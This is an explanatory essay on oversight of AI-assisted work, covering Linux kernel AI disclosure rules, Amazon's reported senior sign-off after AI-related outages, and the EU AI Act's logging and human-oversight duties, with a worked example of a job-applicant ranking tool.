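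By early November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer called for the line declaring AI use, but it still required a human to sign and take full responsibility. The title of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch and suggest explaining this in the cover letter.

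That would keep most of the benefit for reviewers, but the cover letter is an email and usually doesn't become part of the code's history. The LPAR blog objects that when defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI wrote the code. It also raises a concern about copyright, since US guidance asks applicants to separate human work from AI-generated material, and the kernel's licence depends on copyright. It acknowledges that the law is unsettled. The objection about defects is stronger, although the old line would often have been missing too.

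### What Amazon confirmed and what it denied

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases. On 10 March the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for a meeting about this and other outages. According to a copy of the report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

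Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) adds that the note listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", among the contributing factors. A day later Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, a report for Fortune, published Amazon's response:

| | The briefing note, as reported | Amazon's public position |
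|---|---|---|
| The meeting | Treadwell asked staff to attend, although it was normally optional | It was a regular weekly review |
| The recent outages | A "trend of incidents", with AI-assisted changes among the factors | One incident discussed was related to AI, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need it for AI-assisted changes | They do not need it |

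The two accounts of the outages are partly compatible. An engineer might follow an AI tool's bad advice without using any code it wrote, and the meeting may not have covered every incident in the trend. But the accounts of senior sign-off contradict each other. Amazon may have considered the rule and dropped it, or the note may have described a plan for one group of engineers, but these reports don't directly support either explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* makes the reported rule sound even broader, as if every AI-assisted change needed senior approval.

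It is also unclear what Amazon did next. The title of Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* reports a temporary tightening of safeguards, but the article relies on the Financial Times for the sign-off rule. The episode therefore provides no evidence on whether senior approval reduces outages, though it is still a useful example of a rule a company might adopt.

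### One responsible person or two

The kernel's policy makes the submitter fully responsible, but maintainers also review patches and add their own sign-offs, whether or not AI was involved. The rule reported at Amazon would have added an approver specifically because someone had used AI.

That kind of rule depends on knowing who used AI. If AI-assisted changes have to wait for a senior engineer, a junior engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention the AI. Kernel contributors often left out the Assisted-by line even though including it didn't trigger an extra approval. A company could check the logs of its own coding tools, but these might miss code pasted in from an outside chatbot. Requiring senior approval based on what the code does, such as handling payments, would avoid this problem.

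A second person can also catch mistakes that the first one missed. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people failed to fix 43 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code. If a second reviewer had the same success rate and worked independently, the share of defects left would fall from 61 percent to about 37 percent:

$$\frac{43}{71} \times \frac{43}{71} \approx 0.37$$

A senior engineer might do better than this, since participants needed only basic programming skills. But two reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a defect that looks reasonable to one will often look reasonable to the other. They may also rely on each other, as the lawyers at Butler Snow did.

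### Whether reviewers can keep up

Senior approval also takes time. Suppose a senior engineer approves changes for eight colleagues, who each produce five AI-assisted changes a week. At half an hour each, the 40 reviews take 20 hours. Anthropic reports a 25 percent increase in pull requests from business users of its automated review. The same increase here would mean 50 changes a week. The senior engineer could spend 25 hours a week on reviews, cut each review to 24 minutes, or let the queue grow by ten changes a week, to about 130 after three months.

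Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, similarly warned Rogelberg that producing code faster can disrupt the systems for checking it. The kernel already had this problem. In *Practical use of LLMs*, a comment on a Linux news site, a reader called willy (2025) wrote that the kernel's problem "is not that we have too few patches to review". The documentation now includes a complaint that maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified bug reports and untested fixes. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code stepped down in 2026 because of the volume of poor AI-generated patches. A rule that relies on experienced reviewers may fail if the extra work drives them away.

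This evidence is about workload and doesn't show how carefully maintainers read AI-written patches or how many defects they miss. AI can also reduce their work, because a good AI-written fix needs review but maintainers don't have to write it themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports.

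Kernel developers also use AI to review patches, running several leading models on each patch to filter out false findings (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). This could save maintainers time, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems if they tend to miss the same defects.

The kernel's rules for fixing bugs with AI move some of the checking back to the submitter. For any nontrivial bug, the AI assistant must try to write a short test that triggers it, then write a fix and check that it works. If the assistant can't do any one of these things, it must say so. It must never send anything itself, so a person has to decide whether the result is worth a maintainer's time. A maintainer can run the test in minutes and see the bug disappear, which is much quicker than working out from the diff alone whether the bug was real.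 The test can't show that the fix causes no other problems, so the maintainer still has to read the code.

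## The EU AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight

The EU AI Act will require record-keeping and human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and from December 2027 at the earliest. The Linux maintainers, by contrast, could drop their disclosure rule because they had set it themselves.

The Act calls the company that makes a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The list covers tools that help judges interpret the law, for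 example, but not tools that help lawyers write briefs.

### What the maker and the employer each have to do

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

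Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can "effectively" oversee while they are in use, with oversight measures that suit each system's risks and autonomy. The provider can build these measures into the software, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties (European Commission, *Article 26*).

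| | Provider, such as a software company | Deployer, such as an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Builds in automatic recording | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Operation | Supplies instructions and monitors the system after sale | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, and suspends use if it may present a risk |
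| People affected | | Tells people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them |

An employer that uses a tool through the provider's website might not control the logs. Article 19 therefore also requires providers that hold the logs to keep them for at least six months.

An employer can also become a provider, for instance by putting its own brand on a high-risk tool or by turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. The chatbot's maker may also have a provider's obligations. The Commission's draft says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid those obligations if the maker's marketing promotes such uses.

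### When the duties start

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, up to a final deadline, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. Under the amended Act, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026). The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)).

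The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date (2 August 2026 in the original text), unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers a reason not to redesign older systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The amendment's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late standards. Standards matter because the law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has officially published. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came in October 2026 (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)). The others were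 still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for logs or human oversight. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

Official guidance is late too. The Commission had to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but released only a draft, on 19 May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines won't be binding, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. Separate guidance on how to meet the requirements is still to come.

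Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who wants strict rules could also object that the delay leaves the content of these duties unsettled.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for an accounting job, and an AI tool scores and ranks them. The tool fails to recognise Ana's foreign qualification and puts her 38th. The recruiter intends to read only the top ten applications.

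This tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of draft examples, classifies a similar tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override its rankings.

Article 14 lists five things that the people overseeing the tool must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't prescribe particular features, but a provider could meet each requirement like this:

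| What people must be able to do | What the recruiter's screen could show |
|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it | A warning that it can misread foreign qualifications, and a flag beside any it doesn't recognise |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Some low-ranked applications to assess before seeing their scores |
| Interpret its output correctly | The criteria behind each score, with links to the relevant parts of the application |
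| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to move Ana up the list or ignore the ranking |
| Stop it safely | A button that stops the scoring and holds back any rejection emails |

An explanation of Ana's score won't help if the recruiter never opens her application. Reading a sample of low-ranked applications addresses this problem, but it is better at revealing patterns than at rescuing individuals. If the recruiter reads ten of the 190 applications outside the top ten, chosen at random, the chance of seeing Ana's is about 5 percent. But if the tool has misread the qualifications of 20 of those 190 people, the chance of seeing at least one of them is

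$$1 - \binom{170}{10} \Big/ \binom{190}{10} \approx 0.68$$

The recruiter would still have to recognise the mistake. Flagging every qualification the software fails to recognise would be more reliable, provided the software can detect those failures.

To serve the purposes in Article 12, the log should probably record the tool's version, the job criteria, the data the tool took from each application, the scores, and any errors or changes to the settings. An investigator could then find out why Ana ranked 38th and who else was affected.

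Article 12 doesn't clearly require a record of whether the recruiter opened Ana's application or why they accepted the ranking. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when a failure comes from how people delegated or oversaw the work. The rule for biometric systems goes further by requiring logs to identify the people who verified a result, and a recruiter's log could do the same.

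Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough. If bias becomes apparent only after a year of hiring, the logs from the first six months may already have been deleted. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an employer may have to keep logs for longer, but data protection law limits how long it can keep applicants' details.

The people assigned to oversee the tool must be able to stop it. The Act lets the employer decide whether to give that power to every recruiter or to a manager they can reach quickly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the triggers for intervening, and the next person to contact. It would also help to hold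 rejection emails for a day or two, so that there is time to stop them.

### Does a draft escape the rules?

Suppose the employer replaces the ranking with a tool that writes a paragraph about each applicant, which the recruiter then edits and signs. The provider might argue that the tool only prepares material for a human decision.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must also do one of the following: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or perform a preparatory task for an assessment. A system that profiles people can't qualify. In EU data protection law, profiling includes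 using software to evaluate someone's performance at work from their personal data.

Whether a drafting tool qualifies therefore depends on what it drafts:

| Draft | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An email acknowledging an application | Exempt | It doesn't affect the applicant's chances |
| A tidier version of the recruiter's finished interview notes | Probably exempt | It improves work that a person has completed |
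| A summary that the recruiter reads instead of the application | Uncertain | Leaving something out could cost someone an interview |
| An assessment of whether the applicant suits the job | High-risk | It evaluates the applicant and influences the decision |

The recruiter's signature doesn't change these answers. The Commission's draft says a provider can't avoid high-risk status "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. A provider also can't avoid it by splitting the tool into several agents and claiming that each does only harmless preparation, because the draft treats components that serve a high-risk purpose together as one system.

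Summaries are the hardest case to classify. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* includes summarising documents among the functions that may be exempt. But the Commission's draft doesn't exempt a preparatory function if it feeds into outputs that materially influence an individual case. If a summary omits Ana's qualification, the recruiter may not notice and may reject her, as the ranking would have led them to do. Doctors also have difficulty noticing what an AI-drafted note leaves out.

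The Commission's examples don't make the boundary clear. It cites the clause on preparatory tasks to exempt a tool that organises information from CVs, but describes the work as a narrow procedural task. Before the draft guidelines appeared, Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* concluded that tools for tasks such as drafting job adverts and annual reviews are generally not high-risk. This is plausible for adverts, but less so for a draft review that a manager will use to decide on a promotion.

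The provider makes the first judgement about whether its tool is exempt. It must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database, a process that the Omnibus simplified. Authorities can ask for the document, but the provider doesn't need their approval before selling the tool.

### Who pays for harm

A fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate the people harmed. For some kinds of harm, they can claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody can prove the manufacturer was careless.

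The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, and discrimination or purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. So Ana couldn't use it to claim for the lost job, nor could a company in PocketOS's position claim for deleted business records.

A patient harmed by a defective AI tool might be able to claim compensation from its maker. Suppose an AI-drafted note omits a penicillin allergy, the doctor signs it, and the patient later has a severe reaction to the drug. If the software was defective, its maker can't pay the patient less because the doctor should have caught the mistake, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor under national law. This makes it harder to use the doctor as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails.

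The patient would still have to show a defect, and the maker could argue that a tool whose output is meant to be reviewed by a person isn't defective just because it sometimes leaves things out. The directive also doesn't treat information alone as a product. Courts will have to decide how that applies to a wrong or missing sentence in an AI's draft.

Rules on evidence partly address this. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Those rules could come to include parts of the AI Act. In technically complex cases, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely.

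But a company can disclose only the evidence it has. Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, while the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. A provider that deletes its logs after six months may have none left to disclose when a claimant sues.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by fault, including an employer's careless use of AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

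Ana would therefore have to rely on national law and existing EU equality law, under which the employer has to disprove discrimination once she establishes facts that suggest it. The tool's log might contain those facts. Article 86 of the AI Act could entitle her to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision, but not to the log.

### Whether people can provide the oversight the law demands

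The Act requires effective oversight but doesn't define what level of performance counts as effective. The *In Principle* article *Human oversight of AI systems* argues that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is unclear about the duties of organisations that use AI.

A deeper objection is that people may be unable to oversee AI systems as the law expects. Article 14 requires a design that lets them stay aware of automation bias, but Skitka's flight simulations suggest that awareness may not be enough. A recruiter who has been warned about automation bias could still trust an AI system's ranking of candidates too much.

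The Act places duties on the provider and the employer as well as relying on the recruiter's vigilance. Article 14 treats oversight as especially important for risks that remain after the provider has met its other obligations, so the provider should first try to make the tool read foreign qualifications correctly. The employer has to give overseers training, authority and support. If it gives a recruiter an hour to check 200 applications, or 18 seconds for each, it will struggle to argue that it has given the necessary support. The Omnibus weakened the general duty to train staff who use AI, but these specific duties for high-risk systems remain.

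This is a good answer to the criticism that the Act makes one person responsible for everything, but it doesn't show that the oversight will work. A provider could supply all five features in the table above without knowing whether recruiters use them or catch mistakes.

Providers could test whether human oversight works by giving recruiters 200 applications, including 20 in which the AI misread the candidate's qualifications, and having them work at their normal pace. If the recruiters noticed only three of the 20 errors, the provider would need to improve the recruiters' screen or add an automatic check. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test, but it does require effective oversight, which gives authorities a reason to ask for the results. The standards still in development could specify how to run the test.
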